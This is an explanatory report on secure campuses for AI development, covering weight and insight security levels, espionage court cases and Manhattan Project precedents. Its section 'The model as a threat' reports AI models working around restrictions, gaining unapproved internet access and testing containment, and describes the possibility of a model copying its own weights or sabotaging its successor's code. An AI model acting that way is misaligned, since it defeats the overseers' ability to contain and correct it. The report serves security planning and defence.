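# Secure campuses for sensitive AI development

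## What a secure AI campus is, and what exists today

A secure AI campus is one access-controlled site that holds the people and computers of an advanced AI project, and possibly the manufacturing of its hardware. Its builders would bring these together to protect the project from theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. The usual precedent is Los Alamos, the closed town in New Mexico where American scientists designed the atomic bomb during the Second World War. By 2025 people in Washington and Silicon Valley were calling for a "Manhattan Project for AI", according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities.)

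As of December 2026, parts of such a campus exist in the United States, but in separate places and under separate owners. Claims about a complete campus are based on proposals, analogies with other secret sites, or calculations.

### Where the weights, code, data, chips and staff sit

A developer begins with a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, computers feed the network text, images and code, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. After enough repetitions, the weights become useful, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Further training, on human judgements or on tasks that a program can grade, adjusts the same weights until the model follows instructions and solves problems well. Running the finished model is called inference. A computer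 loads the weights, takes in a request and calculates an answer.

Training and inference run on AI accelerators, chips specialised for this work, which operators install by the thousand in data centres. The weights are kept on storage in those buildings and, while the model is running, in the accelerators' own memory. A model with many users needs copies in many places. Engineers also save half-trained weights at intervals so that they do not lose weeks of work when a machine fails, and each saved version could also be stolen.

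Most staff work away from the data centre. Researchers typically write code on laptops in a city office and send it over a network to the data centre, which they may never visit. The methods and know-how they develop for building a model, called algorithmic insights, are held in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Training data and chips come from outside the project. The data come from the open web, publishers and contractors. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report on what a national AI project would face, most AI chip fabrication and packaging (the step that joins finished chips to their memory and connections) takes place in Taiwan, and bringing the supply chains home would take years.

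Some of these assets are much easier to steal than others. Weight files can be terabytes in size, but according to AI Frontiers, copying them is trivial for anyone with unthrottled access. Accelerators are harder to steal because they are heavy and a guard can count them. Staff take insights home in their heads every evening, and locking down computers can't prevent that.

### The vocabulary of closed facilities

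The US government has long had rules for rooms that hold secrets. A SCIF, or sensitive compartmented information facility, is a government-accredited room or building for highly classified material. SCIFs can be small or even mobile. Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*, describe a Department of War plan for about 50 mobile ones. ICD 705, a US intelligence directive, sets the rules for building and accrediting SCIFs. TEMPEST is the name for standards and measures against spying on the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off. A skilled eavesdropper outside the wall can sometimes use these signals to reconstruct what a machine is doing.

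*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by a group of engineers and security specialists, begins to adapt these rules to AI companies. It is named after Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest of five levels set out by the research organisation RAND. Security at that level should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The draft divides a building into a Red Zone, where staff may handle protected information, and a Black Zone, which has no network path to that information. The whole protected network is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to outside systems.

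The draft places a further barrier, the weight enclave, inside that network. The enclave is isolated from the rest of the network and contains the only systems with direct access to the weights. These systems train the model, use it to answer requests, or study its inner workings. Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in the enclave. Researchers, and AI models doing research, try out new code in confined environments elsewhere on the protected network, so they can experiment quickly without direct access to the weights.

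A data diode is hardware that lets data travel in only one direction, such as an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present for, or approve, a sensitive act. Thiergart and colleagues apply it both to entering a Red Zone and to operations on the weights.

The draft departs from government practice by having the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the building, and by using the company's own vetting in place of a government clearance. A company could therefore build to ICD 705 specifications and still not have a SCIF, because no government would have accredited it.

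### Four arrangements, from least to most restrictive

Much of the commercial industry uses the loosest arrangement, ordinary offices with rented data centres. For example, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that the cloud company TensorWave agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of computing capacity on AMD chips over six years. (The industry measures data centres by the electricity they draw.) A developer that rents can grow quickly and hire in any city, but it depends on other companies' technicians, guards and administrators, whom it did not choose.

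A developer could instead put several hardened sites on one closed network. Thiergart and colleagues design such a network, which may include data centres in different regions and even a remote office in San Francisco, provided that every location meets the same physical standard and encrypted links connect them. Each weight enclave must stay within a single building. Researchers would work in sealed rooms without phones, but they wouldn't have to move home or change schools. The draft does not settle whether anyone can adequately secure the long-distance links against a determined state.

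A single campus removes those long links, or at least the ones that daily work depends on. The offices, test laboratories and data centre are inside one perimeter, and the cables between them never leave guarded land. Staff commute daily and go home at night. The drawback is that they must all live within commuting distance of the campus, which will probably be built wherever a very large supply of electricity is available.

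The last type is the closed town, where the staff also live on the site. In wartime Los Alamos, scientists and their families lived in government housing, children went to school behind fences, and the authorities monitored communication with the outside world. AI Frontiers quotes the policy researcher Dean Ball, who objects to repeating this because engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. The bomb project did not have to compete with startups for staff.

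The arrangements are ordered by how much they restrict the people in them, which is a poor guide to how well they protect the weights. Any of the last three could contain the same enclave, with the same walls and the same rules for code. A campus or a town adds control over everything around the enclave, including cables, visitors, and conversations between colleagues. Whether that control is worthwhile depends on how much of the danger comes from those surroundings.

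### What exists by December 2026

On July 30, 2026, the cloud company CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos announced plans to bring commercial AI computing into data centres with SCIF accreditation, for US intelligence agencies and the Department of War. CoreWeave normally rents chips to the biggest AI developers, and Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, sees clearance, more than the supply of chips, as the obstacle. According to the companies' release, CoreWeave (2026) intends to offer training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), evaluation and deployment of models, while Leidos supports accreditation and runs cyber operations. The release gives no site, size or opening date, and the amount of computing will depend on the agencies' needs and federal funding priorities. The plan it describes covers only computing,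 and does not place an AI developer's research staff or any chip manufacturing in these data centres.

The weapons laboratories have a working system, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory called Venado. It moved to a classified network in 2025 and began running o3, OpenAI's latest reasoning model at the time. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each combining an accelerator with a general-purpose processor. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes it as a shared resource for researchers there and at the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), quoted at length in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, reports that an OpenAI representative delivered the model weights by hand, arriving with armed security and locked metal briefcases.

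At Los Alamos, the Venado computer is on the same site as many of the scientists who use it. The people who made the model do not work there. OpenAI trained o3 elsewhere and delivered it, and the chips also came from outside. Venado shows that a laboratory can run a commercial model behind an air gap, but it provides little evidence about developing one there, with hundreds of researchers changing the code every day. Isolating the computer also disrupted existing work, as it would on any campus. According to the passages that van der Weij quotes, moving Venado to the secure network cut off a number of scientific projects that had been using it.

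That loss is one reason for two further machines, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Hewlett Packard Enterprise is to build both with NVIDIA technology. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the weapons laboratories, announced in July that it expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028 (NNSA, 2026). Smaller systems are more widespread. *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* counts seven national laboratories with dedicated AI test machines, ranging from single processors to hundreds of linked computers. The department runs such systems for both classified data and open science. They are used to try out hardware and test models for dangers, which is very different from training a leading model.

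Other parts of government also bring AI models to their classified data. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals to let AI systems from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and other companies into its classified networks (Setty, 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use*). Such deals put finished products on a protected network but don't change security at the developers' own offices and data centres.

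The closest working parallel to the second arrangement, several sites on one closed network, comes from nuclear weapons work. In June 2026, NNSA launched a cloud system with Amazon Web Services for information classified as Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons design (NNSA, 2026). The system connects laboratories, plants and other sites across the country so that weapons designers and producers can use the same tools. It links research, computing and manufacturing across separate sites, but the factories make weapons parts rather than chips.

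None of these projects puts AI research, large-scale computing and chip manufacturing in one place. However, they are all American, and the list is incomplete even for the United States, so it does not show that no such site exists there or in China. A government that had built one would have good reason to keep it secret.

### An illustrative campus

The calculations about staffing, networks and cost assume a campus with 1,500 staff, 1 gigawatt of computing and a model whose weights take up 2 terabytes. All three figures are round numbers chosen for the calculations, and none comes from an actual project.

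The campus's computing capacity is large but within the range of current plans. It is a little more than twice that of TensorWave's contract with OpenAI, and equal to that of the data centre at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina for which NNSA (2026) has begun lease negotiations but made no final award. If each accelerator, with its share of cooling and networking, draws 2 kilowatts, then 1 gigawatt runs 500,000 of them, compared with 2,560 in Venado. The classified AI systems whose size is public are much smaller than this, so experience with them may not carry over.

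A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Copying it over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second takes about 27 minutes.

The hardest choice is what the campus must protect, because that determines how many of the 1,500 staff have to work under strict security. Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on securing weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at an AI company does not require direct access to the full weights, and that SL5 would not oblige the whole organisation to work in a SCIF. If the campus must protect only the weights, most staff could work under fairly ordinary conditions. But the draft by Thiergart and colleagues also covers research and software that would help a rival build a comparable model, and it requires any system with network access to protected information to be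 in a Red Zone. On that reading, nearly every researcher would work in a Red Zone.

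## Deciding what to protect, and from whom

Before designing the campus, a planner has to list what the project owns, who would want each item, and how they would get it out, because the answers affect how the buildings should be built. Thiergart and colleagues propose that builders follow one subset of ICD 705 if the main concern is theft of weights and cryptographic keys, and a different subset if the concern extends to sabotage, theft of algorithmic insights, or an AI model acting on its own.

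To steal the 2-terabyte weight file from the illustrative campus, a foreign intelligence service would have to move all of it, over a cable or on a drive. Limits on outgoing traffic and searches at the door would make that harder. A new training method might fit on one page, and neither measure would stop a researcher from describing it to the same service over dinner.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

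The usual method for matching assets to attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which covers how someone might steal a leading model's weights and what would stop them. The researchers interviewed 32 people, including government security officials and senior security staff at leading AI companies. They focused on weights because a thief needs little else to use the model, and because a developer can protect weights more easily than designs or training data.

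*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC) by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
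| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, in their standard operations | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Insiders are in the middle category of attackers, although they have far less money than a criminal syndicate, because someone like a senior researcher doesn't have to break in. RAND judged that stopping an insider takes about as much investment as stopping a well-funded syndicate.

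The researchers then listed 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting outdated software or tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others are physical (an armed break-in, a device planted in an office) or human (bribery, extortion, a spy who applies for a job). Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each technique was for each class of attacker against an average technology company with only basic security. A defence first appears in the framework at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for the technique it counters. For instance, if only state agencies could read secrets from a machine's stray signals, shielding would first appear at SL4.

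Eight of the 38 techniques were probably infeasible for the three weaker classes of attacker but feasible for states. Others cost less than many security professionals realise. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer.

These scores are rounded summaries of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about weaker attackers but diverged about states, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that matter most to a secure campus. RAND also thinks it may have underestimated the threat, since states keep their best techniques secret. The definitions become more cautious at higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

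The budgets may also become outdated. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI helps attackers find vulnerabilities and launch attacks on a larger scale. If so, $10,000 buys a more dangerous operation than it did in 2024, and a defence calibrated to the old classes will be weaker than its rating implies.

### The attacker in the SL5 draft

The 2026 SL5 draft addresses only the top class of attacker. Thiergart and colleagues describe an operation comparable to about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The attackers have expertise years ahead of anything public and can use infrastructure and access that their state has built up over decades. A planner should assume that some of that access already exists, perhaps in a supplier's network or in a component stored in a warehouse.

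Few projects would attract such an operation. The draft's main example is a developer close to automating AI research, because a state that stole the developer's models could speed up its own research. Such a developer would also earn a growing share of its revenue from using its models internally. This makes an air gap more affordable, since a company that depends on selling access to its best model can hardly disconnect that model from outside networks.

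The draft also covers more than theft. Both RAND frameworks deal with attackers who want to copy something and largely leave out those who want to corrupt or destroy it. Thiergart and colleagues want to preserve a model's integrity and availability as well as its secrecy. They protect its inputs, which an attacker could poison to plant a hidden behaviour, and its outputs, which a rival could use to train an imitation. A planner who relied on RAND's levels alone could protect a model very well against theft and still have no plan for sabotage.

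### Why insights are harder to contain than weights

RAND has since extended its framework to the methods behind the models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop and follow-up work with 20 experts. Its definition of an insight covers methods for designing and training a model, improving it after the main training, running it more cheaply, and getting better answers from it. The report sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) against the same five classes of attacker.

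Size accounts for much of the difficulty. Suppose the campus limited all traffic leaving its weight enclave to 1 megabit per second. A thief would need about six months to send out the 2-terabyte weight file, and guards would have that long to notice. Sending a one-page description of a training method would take about a fortieth of a second. Someone could also describe the method in a phone call or a conversation at a party.

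Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example of a valuable insight that is hard to defend is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which is compact enough to explain in conversation. A company can keep model weights on a few servers, but it can hardly collect every copy of an insight.

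This gives attackers more ways in. The 2026 framework has 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights. They include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, questioning former employees, and drawing information out of a researcher who doesn't realise what they are giving away. The experts ranked human intelligence, which means recruiting or manipulating people, as the most serious category.

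Whether all this is worth defending depends on what a thief could do with it. Anyone with enough chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A stolen insight is useful only to someone who also has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but that person can use it in every later model. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate still held, a rival that stole a year's worth of insights could match the campus's 500,000 accelerators with about 180,000. Some insights lose their value within weeks, though, because other researchers find them independently.

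The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that no one person holds all of it. At ISL2, the company tells only the teams that need to know. At ISL3, it names its compartments and keeps a list of who may enter each. ISL4 adds cryptographic barriers between compartments, shielded rooms, limits on foreign travel and a duty to report certain relationships. At ISL5, staff with access to one of the top compartments may not work in another, nobody works remotely on the protected insights, and the benchmark includes living quarters on the site.

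ISL5 therefore comes close to the closed town. A developer can protect its weights without going that far, because Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Protecting insights at a higher level than weights makes less sense, since the insight levels build on the weight levels and a stolen model can reveal some of the methods used to make it. If the illustrative campus adopted ISL5 as well as SL5, most of its staff would probably live under restrictions that few civilian employers impose.

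Putting everyone on one site also makes it harder to keep information in compartments, because people who share a canteen talk to each other. The fence around wartime Los Alamos did not stop Soviet spies who already worked inside it. Strict compartments, however, prevent researchers from combining ideas from several areas, which is often how they make progress.

The experts disagreed about the physical measures. Some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most from the intelligence community thought they were essential for defending against states. Each group may have been judging by the attackers it knew best.

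### The state of today's data centres

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the research organisation Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the AI data centres now under construction are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. IAPS drew on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. Part of the reason for the shortfall is that a company that loses its weights does not bear the whole cost to its country or its competitors, so it tends to spend too little on preventing the loss.

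IAPS singles out three neglected kinds of attack. Attackers can measure the power use or electromagnetic signals of AI chips to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Independent researchers struggle to study this weakness because the chip designs are not public. Attackers can also tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. Finally, an attacker who is already inside can send the weights out through the management network, the separate network that administrators use to start, update and repair machines.

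The layout of a training cluster makes intruders harder to detect. Conventional data centre security monitors traffic entering and leaving the building. The Foundation for American Innovation's analysis of existing standards points out that in a training cluster, very large volumes of data move between machines inside, where the usual inspection tools are less useful. An intruder who controls the management systems can spread from one machine to many.

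A campus would help with only some of these threats. A wide perimeter keeps an eavesdropper with an antenna farther from the chips, but it doesn't stop a tampered power unit from arriving in a delivery with the proper paperwork. IAPS found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres, a gap that the SL5 draft begins to fill.

IAPS also found that most AI companies have no duty to report breaches. It cites OpenAI, which did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone, with no link to a foreign government.

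### How stolen material has left

With so little reporting, court records are among the best sources on how AI secrets leave a company. The most fully documented case is against Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded it to his own computer. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding was running his own AI company in China while still at Google.

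The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* describes the original indictment, which alleged that Ding copied text from Google's files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. Google's software for catching leaks did not stop the uploads. The indictment also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that he appeared to be at work.

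At the trial, the defence argued that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but let the theft counts stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported on September 1 that Ding was sentenced to one year in prison minus a day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. He is appealing.

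In RAND's terms, this was an OC3 attack by an insider with ordinary access and a laptop. An air gap would have blocked the upload, and a guard who compared faces with badges would have caught the false scan. Neither would have stopped Ding from learning how the system worked and rebuilding parts of it from memory.

In February 2026 prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing trade secrets about processors from Google and other companies. The case has not reached a verdict. Two of the engineers, a couple, allegedly used an even simpler method and photographed hundreds of computer screens, according to The Hacker News (2026). One allegedly took about 24 pictures of the other's work screen the night before they travelled to Iran. Network monitoring cannot detect someone photographing a screen, but banning phones from the room would make such photographs much harder to take.

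The other case began on September 30, 2026, when OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of planting it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had no sign that the employee improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data. The room had no security camera when the recorder was installed. If the charge is true, the recorder was meant to capture conversations, a kind of leak that the insight framework emphasizes and that a weight enclave does nothing to prevent.

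None of these three cases involves stolen weights, but weights have leaked in other ways. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, whose weights leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

Court records also give a skewed sample. They contain people the police could identify and arrest, mostly employees living in the United States. A foreign intelligence service that copied a weight file from abroad would probably never appear in a courtroom. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. The cases are good evidence that insiders steal with simple methods, but they don't reliably show how often states succeed with complicated ones.

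### The model as a threat

The AI model being protected may also be an attacker. Current models write code and operate computers for hours at a time, and they sometimes take steps that nobody approved. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model, one whose behaviour departs from what its developers intended, as a distinct form of insider threat. Such a model might sabotage research or copy its own weights to an outside machine.

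Two incidents in autumn 2026 made this less hypothetical. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company reported that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes actions its model Claude took on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

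Both companies responded by cutting a connection, and a campus with an air gap would do the same for the whole site. That would prevent a model from reaching a public website, but the model could still be dangerous to the people and machines around it. A model doing research on the protected network needs access to code, tools and computing power, and it could use that access to plant a flaw in the code that trains its successor. A human insider could do this too, but a model can work through far more code in a day, and the fence and the guards' searches would not stop it.

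Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to help considerably against misaligned models, because both threats call for isolation and strict control of which code may run. Their first draft contains no measures designed specifically for such models. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked research into models attacking the systems that host them fifth among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. Several of the Gekker paper's contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit from such research, as they disclose.

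### Losses that need no break-in

A rival can gain much of a model's ability as an ordinary customer. In distillation, the rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that it learns to give similar answers. RAND includes this among its 38 attack vectors. The rival doesn't need the weights, only one or more accounts that let it query the model. The model's developer can look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, but it can do this equally well from a secure campus or a rented office.

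A rival can also obtain secrets by hiring the people who know them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the few risks that even the weakest attackers can exploit, and recommend exit procedures from ISL2 upwards. A departing researcher who returns every laptop and document will still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge may save the next employer months of work.

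The table covers a campus with the features described so far: a guarded perimeter, an air-gapped network, a weight enclave and compartments. The campus does not fully protect against any of these threats.

| Threat | Does a campus help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Partly, and more than against the other threats | A 2-terabyte file has few ways out of a guarded site with no outside connection. Tampered hardware and recruited staff could still open one, and copies kept elsewhere remain exposed. |
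| Theft of insights | Partly | Closed rooms keep out phones, cameras and eavesdroppers. Staff still go home with what they remember, and a shared site gives them more chances to learn each other's secrets. |
| Insiders | Partly | Vetting, searches, compartments and the two-person rule limit what one person can take or damage. The perimeter itself does nothing, because the insider has permission to be there. |
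| Sabotage | Partly | Guards and walls stop many intruders. Poisoned data and altered parts can enter with normal deliveries, and a single site is a single target for drones. |
| A model acting outside its limits | Partly | The air gap cuts off the internet. The model can still tamper with code and machines on the protected network. |
| Distillation through public access | Not at all | The imitator needs only a customer account. Withdrawing the model from outside customers would stop this, with or without a campus. |
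| Staff hired away | Not at all | Knowledge leaves with the employee, usually lawfully. Strict rules and a remote location could make more people want to go. |

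## What other high-security research sites show

With no complete AI campus to study, planners have to learn from the records of other guarded sites, which kept different secrets.

| Kind of site | What it guards | Layout | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project sites, 1942–1945 | Bomb designs, enriched uranium and plutonium | Designers in one closed town, production at distant plants | Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos and elsewhere |
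| Soviet closed cities | Bomb designs, warheads and the people who made them | Research, production and housing behind one fence | Wages stopped when the state ran short of money |
| Maximum-containment biological laboratories | Dangerous microbes, which must stay inside | Sealed rooms with air flowing inwards | Microbes left in waste, in samples and in infected staff |
| The Shenzhen chip-machine laboratory | The machine's design and its builders' identities | A guarded laboratory supplied by companies across China | Insiders described it to journalists |

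### Why the bomb designers shared a site

In early 1942 physicists at half a dozen American universities were working on the design of an atomic bomb, and they disagreed about basic measurements. According to the Department of Energy's *The Choice of Los Alamos, NM*, each laboratory had its own values for cross-sections, which describe how likely a neutron is to react with an atomic nucleus. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work, wanted the researchers in one place so that they could compare findings and correct each other's errors. He thought the project's existing laboratory in Chicago was too compartmentalised for this, so he suggested a new one where scientists could talk freely, and conceded that it would need tight controls on contact with outsiders.

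General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the army, liked the security of a secluded site and chose a mesa in New Mexico with steep rock walls and bad roads. The water and power supplies were doubtful, but Groves accepted the inconvenience for the sake of isolation because he expected the laboratory to be small. A campus with 1 gigawatt of computing can't accept doubtful water and power supplies.

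An AI developer also has less to gain from bringing its researchers together, because they already share code and can read each other's results within minutes, wherever they work. The move to Los Alamos gave physicists more contact with colleagues, whereas a move to a campus with strict compartments could reduce contact among AI researchers.

Even in wartime, scientists bargained over the conditions at Los Alamos. Groves at first wanted them to serve as uniformed army officers. According to the Department of Energy's *Establishing Los Alamos*, the physicists Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi objected that a military environment was bad for research. Groves and a senior colleague promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the army never took it over. Bacher joined but promised to resign immediately if it became military. Rabi never moved there but worked as a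 consultant.

### Why production went elsewhere

The project's factories were far from Los Alamos. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the army bought 59,000 acres for plants to enrich uranium and a pilot reactor to make plutonium. It also had to build a town for 30,000 workers, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Oak Ridge, TN*.

Groves first planned to make plutonium in bulk at Oak Ridge too. The chemical company DuPont, which was to build and run the reactors, worried about the hazards. Groves did not want the reactors beside the uranium plants, and the city of Knoxville was uncomfortably close. The Department of Energy also says that Oak Ridge did not have enough electricity for another major plant.

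The army and DuPont therefore chose a third site, Hanford, in Washington State. Their criteria included at least 190 square miles of secure land, 20 miles from any sizeable town, with 25,000 gallons of water a minute and 100,000 kilowatts of electricity, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Hanford, WA*. The illustrative AI campus would need ten times as much electricity. The planners also wanted the reactors and chemical plants at least a mile apart, for security as well as safety.

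Los Alamos became less concentrated as it grew. After a fire in one of its workshops in January 1945, managers moved all plutonium work to a separate site two miles away. About two dozen other outlying areas housed hazards such as reactors and explosives, according to the Department of Energy's *Los Alamos*. After the war, Groves moved some production and assembly work away from Los Alamos so that the laboratory could focus on developing weapons.

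Only some of these reasons apply to AI. A fire in a data centre would not contaminate a city, so data centres have less need to be far from other buildings or people. But electricity still limits the choice of site, and one accident could still stop all work in a single building. Chip manufacturing resembles the work at Oak Ridge and Hanford more than that at Los Alamos, because it needs heavy industrial plant and a different workforce. The Manhattan Project is therefore a precedent for putting researchers together, but a poor one for putting chip factories next to them.

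The Manhattan Project was also much larger than its best-known laboratory. A map published by the Veterans Breakfast Club, an American veterans' group, shows several hundred project sites, including universities and contractors' plants. The project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, or about 86 times the staff of the illustrative campus.

### What Fuchs and Hall passed on

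Groves relied on compartmentalization across the Manhattan Project. Nobody could travel from one site to another without his permission. Workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. The Nuclear Museum describes Los Alamos as an exception, where Oppenheimer insisted on weekly scientific meetings for the senior researchers.

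In return, the people there accepted heavy restrictions. They could not meet relatives or travel more than 100 miles, and censors read their mail. When they visited hotels and bars in Santa Fe, counterintelligence officers listened in.

The controls worked against Germany and Japan, which learned of the project only through rumours. But Groves failed to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, which was also one of his aims, as the historian Wellerstein (2013) points out in *Narratives of Manhattan Project secrecy*.

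Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941, while working on atomic research in Britain. He later came to Los Alamos with a group of British scientists and worked on implosion, the method of setting off a plutonium bomb by squeezing its core with explosives. According to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Espionage*, he passed on detailed designs of the implosion bomb and some early information about the hydrogen bomb.

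Theodore Hall had graduated from Harvard at 18 and was the youngest scientist the project recruited for Los Alamos. According to the Nuclear Museum, he gave a Soviet contact a report on the laboratory's scientists and the basic science of implosion in autumn 1944. His material was less detailed than Fuchs's, but it allowed Soviet intelligence to check the two men's accounts against each other. Neither man knew the other was spying.

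The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* estimates that Soviet spying brought forward the first Soviet bomb by at least 12 to 18 months. That bomb, tested in 1949, was virtually identical in design to the one the Americans tested in 1945. Most of the spies volunteered out of political conviction rather than for money, so checks on bank accounts would have missed them. They also had permission to be on the site, unlike the protesters who broke into Oak Ridge's Y-12 plant in 2012.

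Compartments limited the damage from at least one spy. Oscar Seborer, an army technician, worked on the electrical circuit that fired the detonators and had a limited view of the project. *The fourth atomic spy* (Carr and McGehee, 2021) compares him with Fuchs, who helped develop the implosion bomb, wrote reports with his division leader and knew as much about the weapon as anyone. Oppenheimer's free exchange of ideas made both the research and Fuchs's spying more productive.

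Soviet spies also worked at the Manhattan Project's other sites, so the leaks shouldn't be blamed on gathering everyone at one site. Alan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo spied from the Canadian part of the project, and an unidentified physicist who was already passing information to the Soviet Union transferred to Hanford in 1943. The Department of Energy considers it highly unlikely that anyone could have kept Soviet spies out entirely, given how many sympathisers the Soviet Union had. An AI developer facing a rival with fewer sympathisers might do better.

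A campus might also take years to discover a spy, so having caught none would not show that it had none. The Manhattan Project opened more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Its internal history, written in 1944, still concluded that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from foreign spies. That conclusion was wrong, and the government declassified the page containing it only in 2014, according to Aftergood's *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). Fuchs confessed in January 1950, and historians did not confirm that Seborer was a spy until 2019.

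### Arzamas-16 and dependence on the state

The Soviet Union put more in one place, with weapons designers, factory workers and their families all living behind the same guarded fence. In 1946 it set up a bomb design bureau in Sarov, a small town some 400 kilometres east of Moscow. The town disappeared from public maps and later took the code name Arzamas-16. In the early 1950s a factory inside the closed zone began assembling warheads. In the early years, residents found it hard to get permission to leave, even for a holiday.

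This is the closest historical match for a closed town with its own manufacturing, and it produced weapons quickly. The design bureau's first bomb exploded in August 1949, three years after the bureau opened. But that speed makes the layout look more effective than it was, because the designers had the material from Fuchs. And although the state could order people to move, it did not put its whole nuclear industry in one town. Uranium processing and plutonium production also took place in other closed cities.

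The Soviet state gave residents of Arzamas-16 higher pay and better-stocked shops than people had in most Soviet towns, which made the secrecy restrictions easier to accept. Residents also depended on one employer for their wages, housing and schools.

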